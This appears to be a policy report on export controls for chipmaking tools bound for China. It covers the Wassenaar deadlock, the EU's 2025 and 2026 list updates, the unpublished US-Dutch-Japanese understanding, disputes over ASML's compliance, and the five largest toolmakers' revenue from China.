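The controls that members adopted outside the regime are better evidence. By the end of 2025, EU law controlled exports of advanced chipmaking tools from all member states, 26 of which belong to Wassenaar. Britain had adopted similar controls, and the United States and Japan had their own. At least 29 of Wassenaar's 42 members therefore accepted that exporting such tools should require a licence. Some of the others, such as India or Turkey, might have objected, but Russia was probably the main obstacle to Wassenaar controls that described the tools without naming a country.

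Wassenaar's lists describe goods and do not single out countries such as China. SIPRI calls such regimes "country-agnostic". If Russia left, the members could agree that a certain immersion machine needs a licence, but each government would still decide whether to grant one for China. The United States wants its allies to refuse these licences, and Wassenaar has never had a procedure to make them do so.

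The other members cannot easily remove Russia. The arrangement has no mechanism for expulsion, and CSIS points out that removing a member would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. An attempt could also drive away other members. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have similar controls, so the list is useful well beyond the membership and governments have a reason to keep the regime going.

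The United States has meanwhile become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its officials' contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI. This leaves fewer officials to negotiate an end to the deadlock, which had already lasted three years.

### Parallel national lists

In 2024 many members stopped waiting for agreement and changed their own rules. According to CSIS, France in February, Britain in March, Canada in June and Italy in July each introduced controls that included semiconductors. The Netherlands and Japan, which had already restricted some chipmaking tools in 2023, expanded their lists in September.

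These lists bind exporters in the country that adopts them, but they do not oblige other governments to adopt the same controls. Their coverage of chipmaking tools varies. The Dutch changes of September 2024 dealt specifically with advanced manufacturing equipment, while other governments focused on quantum computers or chips. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that lists within the EU can differ in wording, legal form and the items they cover.

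The differences matter within the EU because goods can move freely between its member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, warned that a company could send a product from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. EU law partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, a member state to demand a licence for an item on another member's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the latest official collection, from July 2026, contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland.

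European manufacturers mostly wanted a common rule. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 engineering companies, urged Wassenaar's members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, whatever Russia did. Some Swedish industry groups wanted a separate EU regime. SIPRI is more critical of controls outside the regimes, because governments that adopt them may bypass the shared technical evaluation and information exchange that the regimes built up over decades.

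### The American licence exception

On 6 September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced new controls on quantum computers, some semiconductor equipment and other emerging technologies. It also created a licence exception called "Implemented Export Controls", which lets an American company send a controlled item without applying for a licence if the destination country has an equivalent control on it.

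CSIS counted 11 countries that had introduced or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, but a country qualified only for those it controlled itself. A government could therefore choose to qualify for quantum computers but not for semiconductor equipment.

The exception rewards countries that adopt the American controls with easier access to American goods. It does not bind foreign governments, and it requires neither a treaty nor Russia's consent. The reward may be too small to change a toolmaking country's policy, because the main cost of controlling chipmaking tools is lost sales to China. CSIS also warned that Washington might return to "long-arm" measures, which apply American rules to foreign companies, if its partners did not adopt equivalent controls.

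### The EU list update of 2025

The EU went further and made a common list binding without a Wassenaar decision. The obstacle was that EU law lets the Commission add only items that the member states have committed to control, either in treaties or as members of the international regimes. Until 2025, the Commission had in practice waited for those regimes to decide before updating the list.

*EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the White Paper of January 2024 suggested a way to make commitments without a unanimous Wassenaar decision. The EU member states could make them themselves and state that they did so as members of the arrangement. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments of this kind. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November, after the European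 Parliament and the Council had two months to object.

Items that Wassenaar had not approved received numbers in a new "500 series". The entry for lithography uses the same formula as Wassenaar's but sets K at 0.25 instead of 0.35. The formula now gives about 36 nanometres for an immersion machine, which is below the limit of 45. The entry covers the machine if it can also align a new pattern with an earlier one to within 1.5 nanometres. Multi-patterning depends on this accuracy, so the entry covers the immersion machines best suited to advanced chips and leaves out less precise ones.

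The EU added more tools in November 2026. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a second group of EU-only entries, based on commitments member states accepted in April. The table compares the main entries.

| Type of tool | Wassenaar list | EU additions, 2025 | EU additions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV machines | The more precise immersion DUV machines | Machines that coat, bake or develop EUV resist |
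| Deposition | Mainly crystalline layers of materials other than silicon | Silicon layers; certain tungsten, cobalt and ruthenium processes | Certain molybdenum and ruthenium processes; reflective layers of EUV masks |
| Etching and shaping | No dry-etching tools | Certain advanced dry-etching tools | Tools that reshape EUV-printed patterns |
| Imaging and inspection | No wafer inspection tools | Certain electron microscopes for imaging chips | Tools that inspect EUV masks |
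| Cleaning | None | None | Two types of tool that clean single wafers |

These controls are law in all 27 member states, so an exporter can no longer avoid them by shipping from another EU country. Britain brought in similar entries on 16 December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The immediate change for ASML was small, since the Netherlands already had its own controls. The Dutch government still decides whether to grant each licence.

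The EU's control list, like Wassenaar's, names no target country, but EU licensing rules still treat destinations differently. A general authorisation lets companies export many listed goods to nine destinations, including the United States, Japan and Britain, without an individual licence. It does not cover China, Taiwan or South Korea, although Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers are major customers for European tools.

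The EU method avoids Russia's veto but still needs the agreement of the EU's own member states, since both updates rested on commitments they had accepted. The EU can control only goods that are exported from its territory or pass through it. Few dry-etching tools or advanced resist-coating machines come from Europe, so the EU's controls on them will have little effect on China unless Japan and the United States control them too.

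## How closely do US, Dutch and Japanese controls match?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now require licences for many of the same chipmaking tools. They differ much more over which customers to refuse and what help a supplier may give after delivery. This is partly because the three governments reached an unpublished understanding, which each wrote into its own law.

### From one withheld licence to three sets of rules

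The first restriction covered only EUV machines. These were on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to send one to China, and from 2019 the Dutch government withheld it. Allen and Goldston (2025) write in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study, that the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders by showing them classified intelligence. In an internal memo of October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentions an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so officials were considering the alliance as well as the military risk.

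The American rules of 7 October 2022 were far broader. For years Washington had stopped sales of advanced chips to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial buyers, and shell companies exploited the difference. The target was still China's military use of AI, according to CSIS's *The Post-October 7 World*, but the new rules restricted advanced chip technology so widely that they broke with nearly three decades of American policy. They also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if they used no American goods. The Commerce Department cited the risk of weapons of mass destruction here too.

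An American official told Reuters that the American rules would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join. No American company makes immersion DUV machines, and Japanese companies could replace some of the American tools that China had lost access to. In late January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to impose controls of their own. They published no text, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word for the result than "deal".

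The Dutch and Japanese governments both announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of tool took effect in July. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls on Semiconductor Equipment* describes a list that includes deposition, etching, cleaning, mask inspection and lithography tools, and so affects most of Japan's large toolmakers.

The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and was narrower. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, covers the more precise immersion machines, three kinds of deposition tool, and pellicles, the thin films that protect EUV masks from dust. The rule affected ASML and the deposition company ASM. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

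Chinese chipmakers used the months between announcement and enforcement to stock up. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Both countries have since added to their lists. In September 2024 Japan restricted certain electron microscopes and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips. The Dutch government extended its control on immersion machines the same month. In the Staatscourant of 15 January 2025, it announced further controls on deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, which took effect in April. Two days later Japan announced plans to add 21 items, including more chipmaking tools. The United States had issued a large update to its controls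 in December 2024, and the timing suggests that the three governments were still coordinating.

### Why neither ally named China

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the 2023 controls in a letter to parliament that did not mention China, Japan or the United States. Her Japanese counterpart, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". CSIS thought both governments probably wanted to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. In March 2023 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in a newspaper interview that his country "won't just swallow this".

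A published agreement might also have helped China in its trade dispute with the United States. China had asked for consultations at the World Trade Organization over the American controls, which it called discriminatory. In April 2023 Chinese officials encouraged the three governments to notify the organization of their arrangement. If the governments had signed a document promising to refuse Chinese customers, they would have found it awkward either to submit it or to withhold it.

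In May 2026 the Dutch government also cited European law, telling parliament that, because of the EU's dual-use regulation, its export controls do not single out countries and it must judge each application on its merits. German officials similarly told Allen and Goldston that a restriction on one country has to take the form of a sanction, and that EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state. Japan's licence requirement also applies to all destinations, which on paper makes it broader than the American one.

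China protested despite the wording. Within days of the Japanese announcement, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his visiting counterpart that Japan "should not help a villain do evil". After Japan's January 2025 announcement, China's commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls to suppress its chip industry.

Keeping the understanding unpublished also creates a problem for the three governments, because they cannot point to a text when they disagree about what they promised. They therefore depend more on the memory of the people who negotiated it. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has lost many staff, including experts who had negotiated such deals.

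### Could the allies go beyond the Wassenaar list?

Dutch and Japanese control lists normally follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, but both governments can also control items it does not list. In 2023, both used existing laws to restrict tools outside the Wassenaar list, which contradicts some analysts' conclusion that neither country may do so.

The Dutch government relied on Article 9 of EU Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation. Article 9 lets a member state ban exports of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the European Commission. Article 10 lets other member states require a licence for the same item. In Dutch law, Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree gives this power to the trade minister, who can use it by ministerial order without a new act of parliament.

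The choice of Article 9 affected how the government justified the controls. In her letter to parliament, Schreinemacher said they were meant to prevent undesirable uses such as military ones, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. In the explanation printed with the order, the government does not mention leadership. It relies on public security, arguing that chips made with these tools could be crucial to advanced weapons. It probably left leadership out because Article 9 does not list it as a ground for controls.

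Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. Article 48 lets the government require a licence when it judges that an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". The government cited this power when it announced the 23 items. Japan gave such controls a firm legal basis in 1987, when Washington pressed for reform after the Toshiba scandal, and that reform allowed Japan to join the American controls in 2023.

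Until August 2024, South Korean law allowed export controls only on items that the international export control regimes had agreed on by consensus. The legislature then amended the law to allow controls coordinated among a smaller group of countries, but as of March 2025 the government had not used this power for advanced chip technology.

Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers cannot by itself explain why allied controls are weaker than American ones. Their case is strong for lists of goods, since the Dutch and Japanese governments have both used their powers to control these. It is weaker for controls on particular customers or uses. The EU has no equivalent of the American Entity List, so its governments would have to use sanctions against a Chinese chipmaker. Japan's list of foreign companies covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military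 uses. The Netherlands and Japan would probably need new laws, or a much wider reading of existing ones, to match American controls on customers and uses.

### The three systems compared

The table shows the main rules. The American and Japanese columns are current as of March 2025, and the Dutch column includes the changes of November 2025.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
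| Immersion DUV machines | Makes none, but required licences for some ASML models | ASML's NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i, NXT:2000i and later models | Advanced machines that use 193-nanometre light |
| Etching and deposition | Listed advanced tools for all of China; other tools if they go to advanced factories | Listed deposition tools; some dry-etching tools through the EU list | Listed tools of both kinds |
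| Components | Parts for controlled tools, and supplies for Chinese toolmakers | Parts specially designed for controlled tools | No special control on supplies for Chinese toolmakers |
| Named Chinese chip companies | Many, including Huawei, YMTC and the toolmaker Naura | None | None publicly |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for advanced factories in Chinese ownership | Case by case | No presumption of denial when the rules began |
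| Servicing | Licence for American support to advanced chip production | Licence for exports needed to maintain controlled tools | Licence to transfer listed technology; wider service controls only for weapons of mass destruction |

US, Dutch and Japanese controls match most closely on listed advanced tools. They differ on unlisted tools. A Dutch or Japanese company can usually sell these to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, but an American company needs a licence.

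Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, predicted gaps between the three countries' controls in February 2023, before the Netherlands or Japan had published its rules. He told a Senate committee that the arrangement would not restrict what Dutch and Japanese citizens could do in China, would not name companies, and would not specifically cover the production of chipmaking tools there. Foreign companies could therefore sell goods and services that their American competitors could not. Two years later, Allen and Goldston still found these gaps.

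Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so a company can sometimes avoid either country's controls by moving production abroad. Allen and Goldston give the example of Japan's decision in July 2019 to require individual licences for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis, Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal and defeated much of the control's purpose. Moving lithography machine assembly abroad would be far harder, but many components and simpler tools are easier to make elsewhere.

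#### How the allies judge applications

In practice the Dutch have been stricter than the phrase "case by case" suggests. When the 2023 rule came out, van Gerven's *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reported that most observers expected the government to refuse licences for Chinese customers. In January 2024, ASML's executives told investors they did not expect to get any licences that year to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japanese officials would not apply a presumption of denial.

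Outsiders cannot easily check either government's decisions. In written answers published by the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025), the Dutch foreign ministry reported 740 dual-use licences for China in the five years to October 2025. This figure covers all dual-use goods and includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The ministry would not disclose how many applications it had refused, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

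The ministry has also given conflicting accounts of what it publishes. It told Nieuwsuur in August 2025 that its monthly lists of licences were complete, including those for China. But the technology site Tweakers, citing Reuters, reported that the ministry had left out licences for DUV machines because publishing them would reveal sensitive business information. Both statements can be right only if the practice changed in between.

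Some Dutch licences leave part of the checking to the exporter. In October 2025, 41 companies held "global" licences for China, which cover many deliveries under one approval. Some of these licences do not name any customers. A company that holds one must have an approved compliance programme and may not deliver to military users, but it decides for itself which buyers qualify.

#### Parts and servicing

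The Dutch rule covers parts only if they are specially designed for controlled machines. It also covers software and technology needed to use the machines. The foreign ministry told the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur that exports for the maintenance of controlled equipment had therefore needed a licence since 2023, and that it judged each application separately. When Nieuwsuur asked in November 2025 for a yes or no on whether any company servicing such equipment needed a licence, the ministry referred the programme to its earlier answer.

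Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government had gone further and declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines already in China. The ministry does not comment on individual companies, so its answer neither confirms nor rules this out. The American rule covers the servicing itself, so an American engineer may need a licence even if the tools and parts involved can be exported without one. The United States cannot close this gap by restricting only its own citizens, because ASML employs many engineers of other nationalities.

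### One machine under changing rules

ASML's NXT:1980i is an immersion DUV machine that Chinese chipmakers can use for multi-patterning. Its legal status has changed several times without any change to the machine. Whether it is controlled depends mostly on the two measures in the EU's lithography entry: the smallest feature it can print and how accurately it aligns layers, which the rules call overlay.

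| Date | Change | Effect on the NXT:1980i |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2023 | Only the Wassenaar entry applies; its formula gives about 50 nanometres, above the limit of 45 | No Dutch licence needed |
| 1 September 2023 | A new Dutch formula gives about 36 nanometres, but the rule covers only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less | Still no Dutch licence needed, because its overlay is above 1.50 |
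| October 2023 | The United States widens its controls on chipmaking tools | ASML has to apply to American authorities |
| 7 September 2024 | The Dutch add machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres | ASML applies to the Dutch government instead |
| 1 April 2025 | The Dutch add equipment that raises the output of controlled machines by at least 1 percent | Such upgrades also need a licence |
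| 15 November 2025 | The EU list takes over the machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less | Stays on the Dutch national list |

The September 2024 change mainly moved decisions on sales from Washington to The Hague, although it looked like a tightening. TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines* reports that ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. The ministry expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that, according to the Staatscourant of 6 September 2024. The Dutch government stressed that the requirement was "not an export ban". It could now approve a sale that American officials would have refused, or the reverse. Whether Washington would accept such an approval depends on the jurisdiction it claims over foreign tools and the exemptions it grants to allies.

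The split of November 2025 is less visible but could matter in a dispute. The Staatscourant of 24 November 2025 keeps the NXT:1980i class in the Dutch order, while the more precise machines moved to the common list. In Bits&Chips' *EU centralizes export controls easing pressure on Dutch tech firms*, Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said the common list had a political advantage because the Dutch government could now send anyone who complained about it to Brussels. The government cannot do that for the NXT:1980i, because the control on that machine is still a Dutch decision.

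### Disputes over compliance

Two disputes have tested how far the allies trust Dutch enforcement. In December 2025 Nieuwsuur reported that in 2024 ASML had supplied Chinese customers with ties to the defence industry. It identified five, including a subsidiary of the chipmaker SMIC, a quantum research academy in Shenzhen, and the 24th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned supplier to the Chinese army. Nieuwsuur found that the institute had received a part used to set up a chipmaking machine. The institute's brochures describe it as the home of China's only national laboratory for military chips, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*.

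ASML did not comment on the customers. In replies published by the Dutch broadcaster NOS (2025), it described the items as older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. It added that a supplier could not judge which Chinese chipmakers should face controls, because national security was the job of governments. The foreign ministry also refused to discuss individual cases. It had earlier called deliveries to China's defence industry undesirable, but now said that export controls do not restrict goods that need no licence.

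The disagreement was about whether the law should have covered the parts, and no one in this exchange showed that ASML had broken it. Nieuwsuur's experts considered the parts crucial to the machines. The ministry answered that a part can be necessary without being worth controlling, for instance when buyers can easily get it elsewhere. Van der Lugt, in *ASML deserved better*, criticised the programme for not identifying the parts ASML had delivered or the systems they were for, and for relying on four anonymous experts. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the ministry's explanation fits the part the institute received.

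In its weakest claim, Nieuwsuur told the ministry that the Shenzhen academy had received a DUV machine, and inferred that the government must have licensed it. That does not follow, because Dutch rules cover only the more capable immersion machines, not older DUV models. The claim also conflicts with ASML's statement that the list contained only parts and materials.

The case did expose a gap in European law. Under Article 4 of the dual-use regulation, exporters must report a planned sale of unlisted goods if they know the goods are for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, so experts consulted by Nieuwsuur thought the duty applied. The ministry disagreed because the embargo is only a political declaration, and the regulation counts only embargoes based on a formal decision by the EU or the Organization for Security and Co-operation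 in Europe, or on a binding UN resolution. A Dutch company that suspects military use in China therefore has no duty to report it unless weapons of mass destruction might be involved. The ministry said companies often report such cases anyway.

The second dispute was potentially more serious because it concerned EUV, the most advanced lithography technology. On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked ASML executives in several meetings whether one of the company's EUV machines could have reached China. The Commerce Department did not say whether it had evidence, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*.

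The same day, ASML denied ever having delivered an EUV machine to China, or any parts or modules specially designed for one, as Reuters reported in cash.ch's *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück*. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is the size of a school bus, so it would be hard to move in secret. Knowledge is easier to transfer, and Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. If that report is right, China could have EUV technology without anyone having smuggled in a machine.

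The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), answered questions from parliament on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. He wrote that the authorities act when enforcement gives them reason to, and that they had no such reason at present. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence. He agreed with Hoogeveen that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls. Without a joint body to examine such an allegation, each government has to rely on its own investigators and on what the others choose to share.

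## What do toolmakers earn in China, and who gains if one leaves?

Any agreement among the three governments would require their companies to turn away one of their largest customers. In their 2024 financial years, the five biggest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) sold $38 billion of machines and services to factories in China, 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. They gave these figures to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which published them in *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025. The committee estimates that the five have 80 to 85 percent of the market. The total leaves out smaller suppliers such as Screen and Nikon in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands, so China spent more than this on foreign tools.

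### China's share of sales

Published figures for the same company often differ because some count only machines, which the industry calls systems, while others add servicing, spare parts and upgrades. In 2025 China made up 33 percent of ASML's system sales but 29.1 percent of its total sales, so it must account for a smaller share of ASML's service income than of its machine sales. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, mistakenly applies the 33 percent to ASML's total revenue of €32.7 billion, which would mean €10.8 billion from China. The correct share gives €9.5 billion.

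| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, machines only | About 40% | 33% | 23% (July–September 2026) |
| ASML, all sales | 36% | 29.1% | 19% (January–September 2026) |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | 34.3% (January–March) | 34.1% (year to March 2026) |
| Lam Research | 42% | 43% (July–September) | 35% (July–September 2026) |
| Applied Materials | 36% | 29% (quarter to October) | 25% (quarter to October 2026) |

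Except for ASML's machine sales, the 2024 column comes from the committee's report and follows each company's financial year. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives the shares for ASML, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. Lam's share is calculated from the report's figures for one group of Chinese customers, which accounted for 25 percent of Lam's worldwide revenue and 59 percent of its revenue from China.

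The toolmakers' Chinese revenue has held up much better than China's share of their sales. At Applied Materials, according to The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026), China's share dropped by four percentage points in a year while sales there grew about 35 percent, to $2.64 billion. Lam Research (2026) reported that China accounted for 35 percent of its revenue in its latest quarter. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) puts that revenue at $2.89 billion and China's share a year earlier at 43 percent. Lam's total revenue was much smaller then, so the 43 percent came to about $2.3 billion.

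ASML's revenue from China has probably fallen, but by less than China's share of its sales. A December 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times puts that share at 19 percent for the first nine months of the year. If it holds for the full year, ASML's forecast of €44 billion to €45 billion in total revenue implies about €8.5 billion from China. That would be roughly a tenth less than in 2025, while China's share has dropped by a third. The share has fallen further because the AI boom has led chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere to buy tools faster than China does.

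According to OpenCapital, a financial data site, KLA's revenue from China rose from about $1.8 billion in the year to June 2021 to $4.2 billion in the year to June 2024, then fell to $4.0 billion. In the first three months of 2026 it was $830 million, slightly more than in the same months of 2025.

### Why sales surged in 2023 and 2024

The five companies' Chinese revenue grew by 66 percent between 2022 and 2024. The committee's percentages imply that it rose from about $23 billion to $38 billion, and that revenue from the rest of the world fell from about $69 billion to $59 billion. China's share of their revenue therefore rose from 25 to 39 percent partly because chipmakers elsewhere were buying less.

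Stockpiling explains much of the rise in China's own purchases. After the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more precise immersion machines, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero in 2024, while orders for the less precise NXT:1980i, which most Chinese factories could still buy, nearly tripled. Factories had good reason to expect the NXT:1980i to need a licence next, and it did from September 2024. China took 26 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

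The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough immersion and other DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, by one estimate in the Hindustan Times. Japanese sales followed a similar pattern. In AllMind's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Tokyo Electron said China's share of its sales fell from almost 43 to 34 percent in early 2025 because some shipments had gone out a quarter early and investment by newer Chinese customers had peaked.

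Stockpiling explains only part of the demand. China's share of ASML's dry lithography machines, an older type that works without the layer of water, also rose from 36 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2024. These machines faced no countrywide control, so buyers had less reason to stockpile them. Many were probably for new factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. State policy supported that expansion, and state-owned enterprises provided 69 percent of the five companies' Chinese revenue in 2024.

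Sales have also lasted longer than the companies predicted. In 2024 ASML's chief executive expected China to provide "a bit over 25%" of machine sales in 2025, but it provided 33 percent. Tokyo Electron forecast in late 2024 that China's share of its sales would fall to 30 percent the following year, according to Alpha Spread's *Tokyo Electron Ltd*. The result was 34.1 percent, according to Envalith, a site that analyses company accounts. ASML (2025) then told investors to expect Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026. Sales did fall, but by October its finance chief, Roger Dassen, was describing Chinese demand as strong for 2027 and beyond. He cited new factories and orders for mainstream logic and memory chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). Applied Materials also said in its *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)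 that it now expected its Chinese revenue to grow in 2026, because of investment in 28-nanometre chips.

Demand from Chinese factories has stayed steady, which suggests that they put many of the tools straight into use. If they had only been stockpiling, their purchases should have collapsed once they had enough machines. A new ban would therefore cost the toolmakers continuing sales as well as the last orders of a buying rush.

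Lam expects a sharper drop. Its finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said China's share would be "meaningfully down" in the last quarter of 2026, with the decline coming from Chinese-owned customers while multinational companies' factories in China kept buying. Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits* does not give a reason for the decline. Toolmakers' figures for China include sales to factories that foreign chipmakers own, so a ban limited to Chinese-owned factories would put only part of that revenue at risk.

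### Income from servicing

A toolmaker keeps earning money from a machine after selling it. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML made €3.29 billion of its €11.66 billion revenue from maintaining and upgrading installed machines, according to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Lam's equivalent business brought in nearly $2.5 billion, or 30 percent of its revenue. Applied Materials earned $1.8 billion from services in the quarter to July, with an operating margin of 30 percent.

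The usual estimate is that ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is a small part of its Chinese revenue, but it should grow as the machines from the buying rush age and need more parts. It would also continue if governments banned only new sales. A company that can no longer sell new machines to a factory can still earn money by servicing those already there, and a control on servicing would end that income.

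### Do Chinese sales pay for research?

Opponents of wider controls argue that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps Western and Japanese toolmakers ahead. The Hindustan Times analysis makes this point against the MATCH Act, a US bill that would force allies to match American controls. ASML was spending about €1.2 billion a quarter on research in late 2025, or €4.8 billion a year. Its gross margin was about 52 percent, so if Chinese orders were as profitable as the rest, they contributed about €4.9 billion to gross profit that year, enough to cover all of that research spending.

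The calculation does not show that research would shrink without China. On the assumptions above, ASML would have about €36 billion of revenue in 2026 without any Chinese sales, more than its total revenue in 2025. The American companies also have substantial cash left after paying for research. Applied Materials expects to return 80 to 100 percent of its free cash flow to shareholders, and Lam's long-term goal is 85 percent. If they lost their Chinese income, they could cut dividends and share buybacks before cutting research.

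Tokyo Electron also accepted a lower profit to do more research. In the year to March 2026, it raised research spending by 11 percent, which was the main reason its operating income fell by 10 percent, according to Envalith. This was only a mild test of its willingness to keep spending, though, because it covers one year of falling profit and revenue was still at a record high.

The argument that Chinese sales help fund research is stronger in a slump. Between 2022 and 2024, Chinese orders more than made up for falling sales elsewhere. A ban in those years would have left the toolmakers with far less revenue while they were still paying for the next generation of machines. Governments that want a lasting agreement have to plan for slumps like this, even if a ban looks affordable in 2026.

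### What would a wider ban cost?

Most of the available estimates are for ASML, and they measure different things. IO+ reports a warning from Dassen that a full ban on servicing in China could reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. IO+ probably misdescribes what these figures cover, because 15 percent of ASML's expected 2026 revenue is almost €7 billion, several times the usual estimate for servicing in China. The figures more plausibly cover the loss of both servicing and most DUV sales there, which would be about three-quarters of ASML's Chinese revenue.

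Critics of the MATCH Act put ASML's potential loss higher, at up to $9 billion a year, according to IO+. This is roughly all of ASML's revenue from China, so it is the most the company could lose directly. Both estimates leave out any sales ASML would make to other customers instead.

Executives at some toolmakers have suggested that such replacement sales would be large. The House committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that chipmakers would build the factories elsewhere if China were shut out. He expected perhaps a "temporary hiccup" but little change to the outlook for 2030. Rick Wallace, the head of KLA, said much the same when asked about the American controls of 2022: customers who did not invest in China would move the investment somewhere else.

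Wennink and Wallace had reason to play down the danger to their companies' growth, just as a company lobbying against a bill has reason to stress it. But the current market partly supports their argument. ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can produce in 2027 and 2028, and Lam has had to delay some shipments because its own suppliers cannot keep up. A company that cannot fill all its orders loses less by refusing one customer. Still, other orders would not fully replace Chinese ones, because Chinese factories buy many machines for ordinary chips, while the shortage is mainly in the most advanced logic and memory chips, which need a different mix of tools.

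These figures don't cover the American companies or Tokyo Electron, which depend on China more than ASML does. Who gains if one of them leaves China depends on whether its rivals have to leave too.

### Has backfilling happened?

The committee's report contains the best public evidence that toolmakers have already taken over each other's sales. It covers "restricted" companies, meaning Chinese companies on any of three US government lists: the Entity List, a Pentagon list of companies with military ties, and a list that bars American investment. ASML and Tokyo Electron can legally sell to most of them. The table shows sales to companies that were on a list at the time. The 2022 amounts follow from the changes the committee reports.

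| Toolmakers | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | About $1.8 billion | $786 million |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion |

The American companies' sales fell by 56 percent while the other two companies' sales more than tripled. Backfilling cannot explain most of that increase, because the Americans lost about $1 billion in sales while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. ASML alone accounted for almost $3 billion of the 2024 total, and it mainly sells lithography machines. No American company makes these, so ASML cannot have taken those orders from Applied Materials or Lam.

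The lists of restricted companies also grew. Washington added YMTC in December 2022, so almost everything YMTC bought in 2022 counts as an unrestricted sale, while its purchases in 2023 and 2024 count as restricted ones. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies would therefore have risen even if YMTC had bought the same tools every year. Both toolmakers' total sales in China were booming too, so the share of their Chinese revenue that came from restricted companies rose by only half.

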